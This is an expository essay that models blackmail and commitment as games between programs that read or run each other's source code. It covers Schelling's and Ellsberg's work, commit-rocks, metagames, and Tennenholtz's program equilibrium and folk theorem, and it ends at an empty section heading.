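# Commitment and blackmail modelled as programs that read or run each other

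## What is blackmail as a game, and what does a commitment change?

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results also depend on what others choose. Blackmail is a simple example. One party makes a demand and threatens harm if the other refuses. The victim would rather pay than suffer the harm, and the blackmailer wants the payment but usually gains nothing from the harm itself. Each can therefore benefit from a commitment, which means giving up in advance the freedom to choose differently later. The victim might commit to refusing, and the blackmailer might commit to going ahead with the blackmail whatever the victim does. It is much less obvious what happens when both try to commit. One way to make the problem exact is to replace the two people with computer programs that can each read or run the other's code before acting.

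A story about a mayor and a crime boss illustrates the difficulty. A newly elected mayor has secrets, and many people plan to blackmail her over them. She livestreams a session in which a hypnotist plants the suggestion that she will never give in. Nobody in her world can break a hypnotic suggestion, so the would-be blackmailers lose interest. This works so well that every new mayor does the same. Then the local crime boss learns a later candidate's secrets in detail. She isn't worried, since she will be hypnotised on her first day in office. On election night she receives a video of the crime boss being hypnotised to blackmail the new mayor even if she has been hypnotised too.

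If his commitment has cancelled hers, she could perhaps cancel his in turn by committing to ignore commitments of that kind, and he could respond with another commitment.

### The payoff table

The boss can blackmail or not, and the mayor can give in or refuse. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for one player. Each pair below gives the mayor's payoff first and the boss's second.

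| | Mayor gives in | Mayor refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Boss blackmails | (-10, 20) | (-100, -1) |
| Boss does not blackmail | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

The figures are illustrative. Only comparisons among a single player's payoffs matter, so the mayor's -100 and the boss's -1 need not be in the same units. The bottom row has the same entry twice because there is nothing to give in to without a demand.

A best response is a choice that gives a player the highest payoff against the other player's choice. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices that are best responses to each other, so neither player would gain by changing only their own.

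Suppose the two choose at the same time, without seeing each other's choice. If the boss blackmails, the mayor does best to give in, because -10 is better than -100. If she gives in, he does best to blackmail, because 20 is better than 0. So (blackmail, give in) is an equilibrium.

There are also equilibria without blackmail. Let q be the probability that the mayor refuses. Blackmail then brings the boss 20 with probability 1 - q and -1 with probability q, which on average is

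20(1 - q) - q = 20 - 21q.

The boss gets 0 if he leaves the mayor alone, so he is willing to do that when his expected payoff from blackmail, 20 - 21q, is at most 0. This means q must be at least 20/21, or about 95.2%. The mayor loses nothing by refusing a demand that is never made, so every q in that range is a best response for her. There are no other equilibria, because if the boss blackmails with any positive probability, the mayor does strictly better by giving in, and if she is certain to give in, he is certain to blackmail.

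The peaceful equilibria are fragile, though. Giving in is better for the mayor than refusing if a demand arrives, and no worse if none does. A mayor who saw even a one-in-a-million chance of a demand would have a reason to switch to giving in, and if she switched, the boss would have a reason to make the demand.

### Who moves first

In blackmail, the boss usually makes his demand before the mayor responds. At that point she gets -10 if she gives in and -100 if she refuses, so she gives in. The boss can predict this, so he blackmails her, and the result is (-10, 20).

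Letting the boss move first does not change the payoffs in the table above. John von Neumann first defined games as sequences of moves and then reduced them to a single stage at which the players choose whole strategies simultaneously, as Myerson recounts in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (2009). A strategy here is a complete plan, such as "refuse if he blackmails me". When the game is written out in plans, "no blackmail, refuse if blackmailed" is still a Nash equilibrium. But the boss no longer has any reason to believe the mayor's plan, because she would abandon it the moment she had to act on it.

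If she binds herself to refuse before the boss decides, and he sees her do it, he compares -1 from blackmailing her with 0 from leaving her alone, and leaves her alone. She gets 0 instead of -10 because she removed an option she would otherwise have used. The binding doesn't have to be perfect, but it must be reliable enough that the boss expects to lose by trying. If the hypnosis fails one time in twenty, he still gains an average of 20 - 21 × 0.95 = 0.05 from trying, so he tries. If it fails one time in twenty-five, his average is -0.16, so he doesn't.

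The central idea of *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), by the economist Thomas Schelling, is that a person can gain by losing options. Schelling put this as a paradox: "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". In his example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who would like to pay $16,000. If the buyer just says he will go no higher, the seller won't believe him, because the seller knows what the house is worth to him. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, and forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. Buying at $19,000 would have left him $1,000 ahead without the bet, but now it would leave him $4,000 behind. The seller can work this out too, and has to take $16,000 or lose the sale.

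Schelling described how this can fail. The seller may find the third party and offer him a small sum to release the buyer, warning that otherwise the house will go for $16,000 and the bet will pay him nothing. A commitment that the other side cannot see or understand only limits the person who made it. The other side may also commit first. Schelling imagined a culture in which everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding, which is close to the world of the unbreakable hypnosis. Whoever makes the first firm offer in that culture wins. But if the two bargain by letter, each may have signed before the other's letter arrives, and then no sale takes place.

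Schelling recommended the mayor's own method to anyone who expects a threat. If that person has already committed to the act the threat is meant to prevent, the threat can't stop it, and the threatener "can only make certain the mutually disastrous consequences that he threatens". One of Schelling's cases is a police officer who carries numbered traffic tickets that nobody can erase. The officer writes down the licence number before speaking to the driver, which makes any threat from the driver pointless. Schelling insisted that obstinacy helps only if it is shown before the other side has committed to the threat.

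### The threatener's own problem

The payoff table leaves out a step. It shows a refusal leading straight to the harm, which leaves the boss with -1. *Extortion and trade negotiations* adds a move after the victim resists, in which the extorter chooses whether to carry out the threat, and carrying it out has to be worse for him than dropping it. If we add that move to the mayor's case and assume that a dropped threat leaves both players at 0, then after she refuses, the boss gets -1 from carrying out the threat and 0 from dropping it, so he drops it. She can foresee this, so she refuses, and the blackmail fails without any hypnosis on her side.

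The boss in the payoff table has therefore already made a kind of commitment, because his action "blackmail" means making the demand and being certain to punish a refusal. Without that certainty, the game would not favour him when he moves first.

Daniel Ellsberg examined how a threatener gets into that position in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968), a lecture he gave in March 1959. He modelled the victim as choosing between resisting and complying, and the threatener as choosing between accepting and punishing. He argued that threats are inherently implausible because carrying them out would leave the threatener worse off, and he named four ways to overcome this. The threatener can bind himself irrevocably, as the hypnotised boss does; put up a forfeit, as Schelling's buyer did; leave the victim unsure what the rational course would be; or appear irrational, or actually be so.

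Ellsberg's example was a New York bank robbery, which the mathematician Bill Casselman retells in *Daniel Ellsberg and the science of extortion*. A woman passed a teller a note saying that the glass on his ledge held acid and that she would throw it at him unless he filled a bag with money. He handed over $3,420. When the police caught her at a second robbery, her glass held tap water. Throwing acid would have gained her nothing and lengthened her sentence, as Tim Harford pointed out in a column on Ellsberg's lecture, InvestSMART's *The art of blackmail* (2013), but the teller did not need to be sure that she would do it to have reason to comply. Ellsberg used the term critical risk for the probability of punishment above which the victim does better to comply. Casselman sets the damage from complying at 20, from acid at 100 and from a refusal that goes unpunished at 0. The expected damage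 from refusing is then 100 times the probability of punishment, so the critical risk is 1/5.

The mayor's critical risk can be calculated the same way. She loses 10 if she gives in, 100 if she refuses and is punished, and, we assume, nothing if she refuses and is not punished, so her critical risk is 1/10. The boss therefore only has to convince her that he is more than 10% likely to carry out his threat, while she has to convince him that she is more than 95% likely to refuse. The thresholds differ this much because she loses far less by giving in than by being exposed, and he loses almost nothing if his attempt fails. With other payoffs, the imbalance could shrink or reverse.

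Ellsberg doubted that theory could go much further. The payoffs and risks in a real dispute are subjective estimates, and he concluded that successful blackmail was an art, beyond the scope of logic. Fixing the payoffs in a table that both players know sets that difficulty aside and leaves only the part of the problem that concerns commitment.

### What the second hypnosis does

The answer to the mayor's question is that neither commitment cancels the other. If she and the boss both go through with their hypnosis, he blackmails, she refuses, and they get (-100, -1), the worst outcome in the table for each of them. The boss's video removes her reason for being hypnotised, because it leaves her only the top row, where she gets -10 by giving in and -100 by refusing. She has not yet had her session, so she does better to skip it. If she had been hypnotised first and he had known, his own commitment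 would have given him -1 when he could have had 0.

So far this is Schelling's rule that the first visible commitment wins. But once the players can predict each other, it is no longer clear which commitment came first. The boss recorded his video because he expected the mayor to see it and back down. Suppose instead that she is known to be someone who would go to the hypnotist even if he recorded it. A boss who can predict this has no reason to record it. But perhaps he is known to be someone who would record it regardless. Each description sounds like a commitment made before the other, and the dates of their actions don't settle the order. The argument relies on the phrases "even if" and "regardless", which leave unclear what each person's behaviour depends on.

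### Programs as commitments

A program is a finite list of instructions that a computer follows to turn an input into an output, and its source code is the text of those instructions. A program halts if it eventually finishes and outputs something. Some programs never halt, such as one whose only instruction is to return to the beginning.

In the program version of the dispute, the boss and the mayor each write and submit a program, which they cannot change afterwards. Each program receives the other's source code as input and outputs its owner's action.

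Sometimes a program needs its own source code as well. If the mayor's program is to work out what the boss's program would do against it, it has to supply the text of the opponent that the boss's program would be facing, which is its own. Whoever runs the game can simply pass both texts to both programs. A program can also manage without this help, which may seem impossible, since a text that contained a full copy of itself would have to contain a copy of the copy, and so on. The way round this is to include a copy of only one part, together with instructions for rebuilding the whole from it. It can be done in English:

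> Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows that instruction writes out the instruction in full. Programmers call a program that prints its own text a quine. In 1938 the logician Stephen Kleene proved a theorem which guarantees that any program can be rewritten to obtain its own text in a similar way and then compute with it.

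Programs suit the problem because a program's text states completely what its owner will do, and the other side can read it. Schelling observed that in real bargaining neither party can tell exactly how strong a commitment is, and that much of the evidence for it reaches the other side through newspapers or hearsay. Source code removes both doubts because it specifies the output for every opponent, including those it never faces, and spells out every condition. The boss who blackmails "regardless" becomes a program that ignores its input. The ordinary blackmailer, who gives up when he sees the livestream, becomes a program that checks whether the mayor's program would give in. Both players submit their programs without seeing the other's, so neither goes first, but what one program does can still depend on the other.

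A program that can read another program's source code may still be unable to tell what it will do. Two programs can look different and behave identically, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine, for every program, whether it halts. Running the other program to find out can also fail, because if the other program is doing the same in return, neither ever outputs an action.

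## How is the dispute written as two programs?

The boss's program is C and the mayor's program is M. C outputs 1 to blackmail the mayor and 0 to leave her alone. M outputs 1 to give in and 0 to refuse. M has to output something even when C outputs 0, but in that case its output doesn't affect the payoffs.

| Outputs (C, M) | What happens | Payoffs (mayor, boss) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | He blackmails, she gives in | (-10, 20) |
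| (1, 0) | He blackmails, she refuses | (-100, -1) |
| (0, 1) or (0, 0) | No blackmail | (0, 0) |

The five pairs of short programs below show the main ways the dispute can go. They are written in pseudocode, which looks like code but uses some ordinary English. The English makes the programs easy to read but hides an ambiguity that can change who gets what.

### Five pairs

In pair 1, the boss blackmails only if it will work, and the mayor's program checks for exactly that kind of blackmailer.

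```
C:  if [M outputs 1 if C outputs 1]:
        output 1
    otherwise:
        output 0

M:  if C's text is the text above:
        output 0
    otherwise:
        (not specified)
```

M finds that C's text matches, so it outputs 0. C's condition fails, so C outputs 0 as well, and the payoffs are (0, 0). Both programs are conditioners, meaning each one's output depends on the other.

Pair 2 is a first attempt at the boss in the video.

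```
C:  output 1

M:  (not specified)
```

His "even if" could mean that he takes some account of what she has done, but he doesn't say how, so the simplest translation is a program that ignores M. The outcome isn't settled until someone writes M, but the payoffs will be either (-10, 20) or (-100, -1), so the mayor can no longer get 0.

Pair 3 keeps that C and fills in M.

```
C:  output 1

M:  if C's text is the conditioner from pair 1:
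        output 0
    otherwise:
        output 1
```

C is not the conditioner from pair 1, so M outputs 1 and the payoffs are (-10, 20). This M, called the selective refuser below, refuses a boss who would back down and gives in to one who wouldn't.

In pair 4, neither program looks at the other.

```
C:  output 1

M:  output 0
```

The payoffs are (-100, -1). This is what happens if the boss and the mayor both go through with their hypnosis.

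In pair 5, each program runs the other before it outputs anything.

```
C:  run M
    if M outputs 1 when C outputs 1:
        output 1
    otherwise:
        output 0

M:  run C
    if C outputs 0 when M outputs 0:
        output 0
    otherwise:
        output 1
```

C needs M's output before it can finish and M needs C's, so neither halts. The payoff table has no entry for this. Giving the pair a payoff would require adding a rule about what the boss and the mayor do when their programs produce nothing.

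### Why "rock"?

A commit-rock is a program that outputs the same action whatever program it faces. Both programs in pair 4 are commit-rocks, and so is C in pairs 2 and 3. The name comes from online discussions of games like the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. People in these discussions sometimes imagine playing against a rock with the word "defect" written on it. A rock can't predict anyone or respond to an offer, so its "choice" doesn't depend on the other player.

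In Mikhail Samin's LessWrong essay *How to Give in to Threats*, the threatener is instead a stone with "Threat" written on it. Samin advises treating the stone like any other threatener, even if nothing you do seems to affect it. His reason is that people who respond only to the threat, and ignore what is inside the thing making it, will have fewer stones thrown at them.

An obvious objection is that a driver should swerve to avoid a boulder rolling towards the car. But the boulder is not rolling because drivers swerve, whereas someone who throws stones marked "Threat" may be doing it because people give in. A commit-rock in the program game can be like the thrown stone. C ignores M, but the boss who wrote C may have chosen it because he expected a mayor's program that gives in to rocks. The selective refuser is such a program. It pays 20 to a boss who submits a rock and nothing to a boss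 who submits the conditioner from pair 1, so a boss who expects to face it has good reason to submit the rock.

### What "if C outputs 1" means

C's condition in pair 1 is "M outputs 1 if C outputs 1". A computer could not run this as it stands, because it doesn't specify how C should check whether the condition holds.

Interpreting the "if" in C's condition as elementary logic does can leave C with no output that is consistent with its instructions. A logician usually counts "B if A" as false only when A is true and B is false, so it is true whenever A is false. Suppose M outputs 0. If C also outputs 0, then "C outputs 1" is false, so the whole condition is true and the instructions require C to output 1. If C outputs 1, the condition is false and the instructions require 0.

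What C needs is a test of how M would respond. It could do this in at least three ways:

- (a) C runs M on C's own text, and outputs 1 if M outputs 1.
- (b) C runs M on the text of a program that always outputs 1, and outputs 1 if M outputs 1.
- (c) C looks up M's response to blackmail in a table that lists how M responds to each action.

If M is a commit-rock, C gets the same result from any of the three tests. A mayor's program that always refuses fails all three, so C leaves her alone, and one that always gives in passes all three. The results can differ only when M's output depends on the text it receives.

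The selective refuser's output does depend on the text. Suppose it checks for the full text of whichever version of C it is facing. With version (a), C runs M on C's own text. The text matches, so M outputs 0, which makes C output 0. M receives the same text in the game itself and outputs 0 there too, so the payoffs are (0, 0).

In version (b), C runs M on the one-line program "output 1". M finds no match and outputs 1, so C outputs 1 and goes ahead with the blackmail. But in the game M receives C's own text, which is a different program and does match, so M refuses and the payoffs are (-100, -1).

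Version (c) can't start, because no correct table exists. The selective refuser outputs 1 against the commit-rock and 0 against version (b), although both programs blackmail the mayor, so it has no single response to blackmail. If someone filled in the table anyway, writing "refuses" would lead to (0, 0) and "gives in" to (-100, -1).

In version (a), the words "if C outputs 1" no longer have any effect. M's output is fixed once it receives C's text, so C computes that output and then returns the boss's best response to it. Version (b) is closer to the original English, since it is about what would happen if the boss were certain to blackmail. But a boss who was certain to blackmail would have submitted a different program, and M reads whichever program he submits.

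### The branch left blank

Pair 1 leaves M's second instruction blank because M supposedly never reaches it. That is true in version (a), where M only receives the text it checks for. In version (b), C runs M on "output 1", and M reaches the blank. If the blank contains 0, C outputs 0 and the payoffs are (0, 0). If it contains 1, C outputs 1 and the payoffs are (-100, -1). If it contains an endless loop, C never halts. An instruction that M would not reach in the game can therefore decide the result, because C may reach it while testing M. The outcome given for pair 1 holds for every way of filling the blank only if C uses version (a), so that is probably the best reading of the original condition.

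If the blank is filled with 0, M outputs 0 to everyone, and its check of C's text is pointless. If it is filled with 1, M is the selective refuser. Both get 0 against version (a), but if the boss submits a commit-rock that blackmails, the M that always outputs 0 gets -100 and the selective refuser gets -10. The mayor who watched the boss's video wanted to know which of these she should be, and pair 1 doesn't settle this because it leaves out the relevant line.

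### Reading a text, running it and receiving its output

These programs have different kinds of access to each other. The selective refuser reads C's text and compares it with a stored text. Versions (a) and (b) of C run M. A mayor with a table of responses doesn't need to read or run C, because she only needs to know C's output.

Comparing two texts always finishes, whatever the other program does. But it detects only wording, which the boss can change without changing how his program behaves. Suppose he adds a blank line to version (a). The selective refuser no longer finds a match, so it outputs 1 when C runs it on the new text. C then outputs 1, M gives in, and the payoffs change from (0, 0) to (-10, 20). The mayor could write M to ignore blank lines, but the boss could then reorder the instructions. No general method can recognise every program that behaves like a given one, for much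 the same reason that none can determine which programs halt.

M contains a copy of C's text, so M is longer than C. C can't also contain a full copy of M, because each program would then be longer than the other. Each program can instead contain instructions for rebuilding the other's text, using a version of the trick behind quines.

Running the other program avoids the problem with wording, since an extra blank line in M would make no difference to a C that runs it. C can also run M on any input, including the text of an opponent that M will never meet, which is how version (b) works. But C has to wait for M to finish, which may never happen, and each run reveals M's output for only one input. Version (b) therefore shows how M treats a commit-rock, but not how M treats C.

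If M receives only C's output, C must finish first. This brings back the order of moves in ordinary blackmail, which the program game was meant to remove. M also can't distinguish a commit-rock from a conditioner that has decided to blackmail, because both output 1. M is therefore just a table with two entries, and only the response to 1 affects the payoffs. The mayor can give in to every demand or refuse every demand, but she can't refuse selectively.

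The same difference appears in the story of the hypnotists. A demand would show the mayor only the boss's output. The video he sends her shows something more like his program, and she can see from it that refusing will not change what he does. If she followed Samin's advice about the stone, she would act as though she had received only the demand.

### Where the commitment is

Commitment enters the problem through the rules under which these programs run. The programs themselves only produce outputs, and none of them contains an instruction called "commit".

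*Pre-Commitment*, a LessWrong wiki page last edited in 2021, separates formal pre-commitment from effective pre-commitment. Formal pre-commitment is a specific act that others can see, such as making a public statement, handing over a deposit or rewriting one's own source code. Effective pre-commitment doesn't require any act. If the universe is deterministic, meaning that its present state fixes everything that will happen, people are already committed to whatever they will do, and someone who knew enough about them could predict it. On this view, formal pre-commitment is just easier to predict.

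Every program in the game is committed in the effective sense. The conditioner in pair 1 is as firmly tied to its rule as the rock in pair 2 is to its action. In pair 3, the boss and the mayor both submitted programs that they can't change, so it is misleading to say that only the boss committed. The difference is that C's output is the same against every opponent, while M's output varies.

The players can rely on this only because neither can swap programs later, each program receives the other's real text, and the output takes effect even if its owner would regret it. In pair 4, a boss who found out that M always refuses would want to change his output to 0, to get 0 instead of -1. If he could, the text of C would be a non-binding announcement, like the claim of Schelling's house buyer that he would pay no more. The model needs no separate act of commitment only because it gives both players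 perfect commitment from the start.

This makes the model a poor fit for weaker commitments. According to *Pre-Commitment*, game theorists often count people as committed when the penalty for backing out outweighs anything they would gain from it. The buyer's bet worked this way, but he could still have paid the forfeit and bought the house. A program can't back out by accepting a penalty unless someone adds that option to the game.

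Even perfect commitment achieves nothing by itself. The boss submits the same one-line program in pairs 3 and 4, and gets 20 in one and -1 in the other. His commitment to blackmail brings him money only if the mayor's program reads it and gives in as a result. She can stop it from working by submitting a program that doesn't read his, although against this particular boss she would lose 90.

### Earlier versions of the idea

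Game theorists were studying strategies that respond to other strategies well before anyone wrote the blackmail dispute as code. Nigel Howard developed a theory of metagames in the 1960s and set it out in *Paradoxes of Rationality* (1971). In a metagame, a player's strategy specifies a choice for each strategy the other player might have.

For the boss and the mayor, the construction goes up one level at a time. At the bottom, the boss has two actions. The mayor then chooses one of four functions, each of which gives a response to each of his actions. Next, the boss can choose one of 16 functions, each of which gives an action for each of her four. One of the 16 is "blackmail if her function gives in to blackmail, otherwise don't", which is version (c) of the conditioner. At the following level, the mayor assigns one of her four original functions to each of his 16. She can do this in 4^16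 ways, more than four billion, including "refuse if his function is the conditioner, otherwise give in", which is the selective refuser.

The table that version (c) needs does exist here, because the conditioner responds to one of the mayor's four simple functions and never to her full strategy. Each function responds only to functions from the level below, so every combination produces an outcome and nothing like pair 5 can occur. But someone has to decide where the levels stop, and the other side cannot respond to whoever chooses at the top level. This is the mayor's original difficulty about who can ignore whose commitment. Programs remove the levels, because any program can receive the text of any other, including one that receives its text in return.

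Economists and decision theorists took up that possibility in the 1980s. Preston McAfee considered players whose programs receive each other's code in an unpublished 1984 paper. Ken Binmore modelled rational players as computing machines in 1987, and used an argument like Turing's to show that no machine could correctly predict every possible opponent. In 1988 J. V. Howard described a program for the prisoner's dilemma that compares its opponent's text with its own, cooperates if the two are identical and defects otherwise. Two players who both submit this program will cooperate, and it will defect against a program that always defects.

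## Which pairs of programs are stable?

The five pairs show what happens once both programs are submitted, but not why anyone would submit them. A pair is stable when neither player could have done better by submitting a different program against the other's. Pair 4, where a rock that blackmails meets a rock that refuses, is unstable because the boss and the mayor would each wish they had submitted a different program once they saw the other's.

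### The same table again

Suppose each side can choose between only two programs. The boss can submit either the blackmailing rock or version (a) of the conditioner, which runs M on C's own text and copies M's output. The mayor can submit either a rock that always refuses or the selective refuser from pair 3, which refuses the conditioner and gives in to every other text.

The top row of the table below shows the outcomes of pairs 3 and 4. In the bottom row, the conditioner leaves the mayor alone because both of her programs refuse when the conditioner runs them on its own text.

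| | Mayor submits the selective refuser | Mayor submits the refusing rock |
|---|---|---|
| Boss submits the blackmailing rock | (-10, 20) | (-100, -1) |
| Boss submits the conditioner | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

This is the payoff table of the original blackmail game, except that submitting the blackmailing rock replaces blackmailing and submitting the selective refuser replaces giving in. The equilibria are therefore the same too. The blackmailing rock and the selective refuser are best responses to each other. The conditioner is stable only against a mayor who submits the refusing rock with probability at least 20/21.

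Against either program the boss might submit, the mayor does at least as well with the selective refuser as with the refusing rock. The selective refuser saves her 90 against the blackmailing rock and does equally well against the conditioner. But it also gives the boss a reason to submit the blackmailing rock, which is worse for her than the conditioner. If he expects the refusing rock, he submits the conditioner and leaves her alone.

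The table also shows that pair 1 is stable if the line it left blank is filled with 0, but not if it is filled with 1. With 0, the boss gains nothing by switching to any other program. With 1, which makes M the selective refuser, he gains 20 by switching to the rock.

### Why better recognition need not help

The mayor's trouble seems to be that the selective refuser checks for only one text, so the boss gets round it by submitting another. She would like a program that refuses a boss who picked the rock to exploit her, and gives in only to a boss who would have picked it anyway. But both bosses submit the same one-line program, "output 1", which doesn't show why its author wrote it.

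Suppose the boss adds a third program, which checks M's text, blackmails the selective refuser and leaves every other program alone. The mayor can respond with a program that recognises and refuses both this program and the conditioner. The boss then goes back to the plain rock, or writes something that isn't on her list. If her program gives in, he has found the program to submit. If it refuses, and she extends it to refuse everything else he might write, it behaves exactly like the refusing rock, and she loses 100 if he did submit a rock.

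She learns more from a longer list about the program she faces. But against a program that will blackmail her whatever she does, giving in is still worth -10 and refusing is still worth -100. So the original question arises again at every layer, with "a program that ignores my newest program" in place of "a boss who ignores my commitment".

The essay *Confusions re: Higher-Level Game Theory* describes a hierarchy of this kind, in which one strategy responds to what the opponent plans to do and a higher one responds to the opponent's whole decision procedure. Its example is Chicken, where two drivers head for each other and each wants the other to swerve. A driver who can inspect the other's procedure, and finds that it always picks the best response, throws the steering wheel out of the window. The other driver then swerves. The more sophisticated player wins by committing unconditionally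 against an opponent who responds sensibly to commitments.

A comment under the LessWrong post *What a reduction of "could" could look like* makes the same point with a game in which neither side starts with an advantage. Two programs read each other's source code, and each asks for a whole number of dollars. If the requests add up to 10 or less, each player gets what it asked for; otherwise both get nothing. Consider a program that asks for 5 against a copy of itself but makes the best response to any opponent whose demand is unconditional. If one player switches to the program "return 9", the other player's program asks for 1, because 1 is better than nothing. The player who switched gets 9 instead of 5, so the original program is not a best response to itself.

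Another commenter accepted that this would count heavily against the program in a tournament, but was less sure that taking the 1 is a mistake. If someone left a "9" rock because they expected you to take 1, the rock is like Samin's thrown stone. But if they would have left it anyway, asking for 5 gets you nothing. The commenter couldn't formalize this argument, and the difficulty is the same one the mayor faces, since she can't tell from the rock's text which of the two cases she is in.

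In the ten-dollar game, a program that asks for 5 if the other program's text is identical to its own, and for 10 otherwise, is in equilibrium with itself. An opponent who submits anything else gets nothing, so nobody gains by switching. The program is stable because it does not always make the best response. Against "return 9", for example, it asks for 10 and gives up the dollar it could have had by asking for 1.

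### Program equilibrium

Moshe Tennenholtz gave this kind of stability its name. The program game is the one the boss and the mayor have been playing, in which players submit programs that receive each other's source code. A program equilibrium, as Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, defined it, is a Nash equilibrium of the program game. Write u(C, M) for the payoffs that follow when C and M receive each other's text. The pair (C, M) is then a program equilibrium if

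- u_boss(C', M) ≤ u_boss(C, M) for every program C' the boss could submit, and
- u_mayor(C, M') ≤ u_mayor(C, M) for every program M' the mayor could submit.

If the boss switches to a new program C', both outputs can change, because M receives the text of C' and may respond to it. To decide whether to switch, he must therefore work out what M would do against C'. In the original game, he could hold the mayor's action fixed.

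The definition needs a payoff for every pair of programs, which is a problem if some pairs never halt. Tennenholtz used a simple language without loops, in which every program finishes, and added that in a richer language each program would have to reach an action whatever the other programs were. Anyone who submitted a faulty program would receive a very low payoff. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) leaves the payoffs undefined when programs fail to halt against each other. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) restricts players to a set of programs in which every program outputs an action against every other.

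There is more than one such set. Version (a) of the conditioner and a mayor's program that runs C each halt against every rock and every program that only compares texts, but a set containing both could produce an endless loop like the one in pair 5. From here on, the boss and the mayor may submit any program that outputs an action whatever text it receives. Version (a) fails that test because it would run forever on the text of an endless loop. But the mayor can't submit an endless loop, so the boss can safely use version (a) too.

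Programs may also toss coins, which lets them output 1 with some probability. The other program can read that probability but not the outcome of the toss.

Some program equilibria don't require either program to read anything. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if two definite actions form a Nash equilibrium of the original game, the two rocks that output those actions form a program equilibrium. A rock ignores its input, so a player facing one can only choose an output, and their own rock already outputs a best response. In the blackmail game, a rock that blackmails and a rock that gives in are therefore stable at (-10, 20), and a rock that never blackmails and a rock that refuses are stable at (0, 0).

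Programs that can read each other can reach equilibria that the original game doesn't have. Tennenholtz traced the idea to John von Neumann's design for computers, in which a program is both a list of instructions and a file that other programs can read. Tennenholtz's first example is the prisoner's dilemma, played with the kind of text-comparing program that J. V. Howard described in 1988. Two copies of this program are in equilibrium because a player who submits a different one faces defection and does worse than under mutual cooperation.

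### What can be stable: the folk theorem

Game theorists have long had results of this type for repeated games, which they call folk theorems because the idea was common knowledge in the field before anyone published it. If the same two people play many times, each can keep the other to an agreement by threatening to punish a breach in later rounds, which makes a very wide range of agreements stable. Tennenholtz proved that programs can do the same in a game played only once, because a program can read the other side's program and respond to a coming breach before either side has acted.

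For two players, the theorem states that a pair of payoffs can arise in a program equilibrium if and only if it meets two conditions:

1. The payoffs are feasible, which means the players could obtain them on average by each choosing an action, or tossing their own coin between actions.
2. Each player gets at least their minimax value, the lowest payoff to which the other player can hold someone who responds as well as possible.

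In the blackmail game, the mayor's minimax value is -10 and the boss's is 0. If the boss blackmails with probability p, the mayor gets -10p on average by giving in and -100p by refusing, so she gives in. He hurts her most by setting p to 1, which leaves her with -10. The mayor can hold the boss to 0 by refusing with probability 20/21 or more, because his expected payoff from blackmail is then at most 0. She can't push him lower, because he can always get 0 by leaving her alone.

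To prove that the two conditions are enough, take any plan that meets them. A plan specifies how likely each player is to take each action. Both players submit the same text:

```
if the other program's text differs from this text:
    act so as to hold the other player to the minimax value
otherwise:
    carry out my owner's part of the plan
```

Each copy also receives a label identifying its owner, so the same text can do different things for the boss and the mayor. Two programs can't each contain a full copy of the other, but programs that share a text don't need to, because each can compare the text it receives with its own.

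If both players submit this text, the comparison succeeds and they get the planned payoffs. If one of them submits anything else, the other's copy finds a mismatch and punishes, however clever the new program is and even if it would have behaved well. The player who switched then gets at most the minimax value. The plan already gave at least that much, so neither player gains by switching.

The conditions are also necessary. The first is necessary because the two programs toss separate coins, so the players could have obtained whatever the programs output by tossing coins of their own. The second follows from von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928, which shows that each player in a two-player game has a rule for choosing actions that secures at least the minimax value, whatever the other does. If a player were getting less, the pair of programs would not be stable, because that player could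 switch to a program that follows this rule and ignores the other program. Even if the other program read the rule, it couldn't push that player below the minimax value. In the blackmail game, the boss gets 0 with a program that never blackmails, and the mayor never gets less than -10 with one that always gives in.

### The boss and the mayor split the difference

The theorem allows (-10, 20), where the boss always blackmails and the mayor always pays. It allows (0, 0), where he leaves her alone. It also allows (-5, 10), halfway between the two, where he blackmails half the time and she always pays. These are the programs for the last of these, again as one text for both players:

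```
C and M:
if the other program's text differs from this text:
    if I act for the boss:   output 1
    if I act for the mayor:  output 0
otherwise:
    if I act for the boss:   toss a fair coin
                             heads: output 1
                             tails: output 0
    if I act for the mayor:  output 1
```

When both players submit this program, the texts match. They get (-10, 20) if the fair coin lands heads and (0, 0) if it lands tails, so their average payoffs are (-5, 10).

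If the mayor submits a different program, C finds a mismatch and blackmails her for certain. She then gets -10 if her program gives in, -100 if it refuses, and something in between if it chooses at random. Her best outcome from switching is therefore -10, which is worse than the -5 she gets by not switching.

Suppose instead that the boss submits another program, such as the blackmailing rock. M finds a mismatch and refuses. The boss then gets -1 if his program blackmails and 0 if it doesn't, instead of the 10 he got before. Neither of them gains by switching, so the pair is stable.

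No pair of programs that ignore each other could be stable at these payoffs. If the mayor were certain to give in, the boss would blackmail her every time. He holds back half the time only because M would detect it if he submitted a program that didn't.

The coin doesn't have to be fair. If he blackmails with probability p and she always pays, the payoffs are (-10p, 20p), and the theorem makes every value of p from 0 to 1 stable. There are stable pairs in which she sometimes refuses too. When she refuses with probability q, the payoffs are

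mayor: -p(10 + 90q)
boss: p(20 - 21q).

A program equilibrium can be wasteful as well as unfair. If p is 1/10 and q is 1/2, for example, the boss blackmails one time in ten, the mayor refuses half of those demands, and he exposes her one time in twenty. They get (-5.5, 0.95). Both would be better off at (-5, 10), but neither can get there alone, because any change of program triggers the punishment.

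We can't tell who yields just from knowing that a pair of programs is an equilibrium. The original game already had one equilibrium in which the mayor pays and others in which the boss leaves her alone, and the program game keeps these payoffs and adds everything between them. If anything, the players now have more to disagree about. The boss wants both of them to submit the text in which p is 1, while the mayor prefers the one in which p is 0. If each submits their own favourite, the texts differ, C blackmails, M refuses, and they get (-100, -1). They are like the two people in Schelling's story who bargain by letter and each sign before the other's letter arrives. To predict or recommend a text, we would need something besides stability, such as a standard of fairness.

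### Commitments that are not programs

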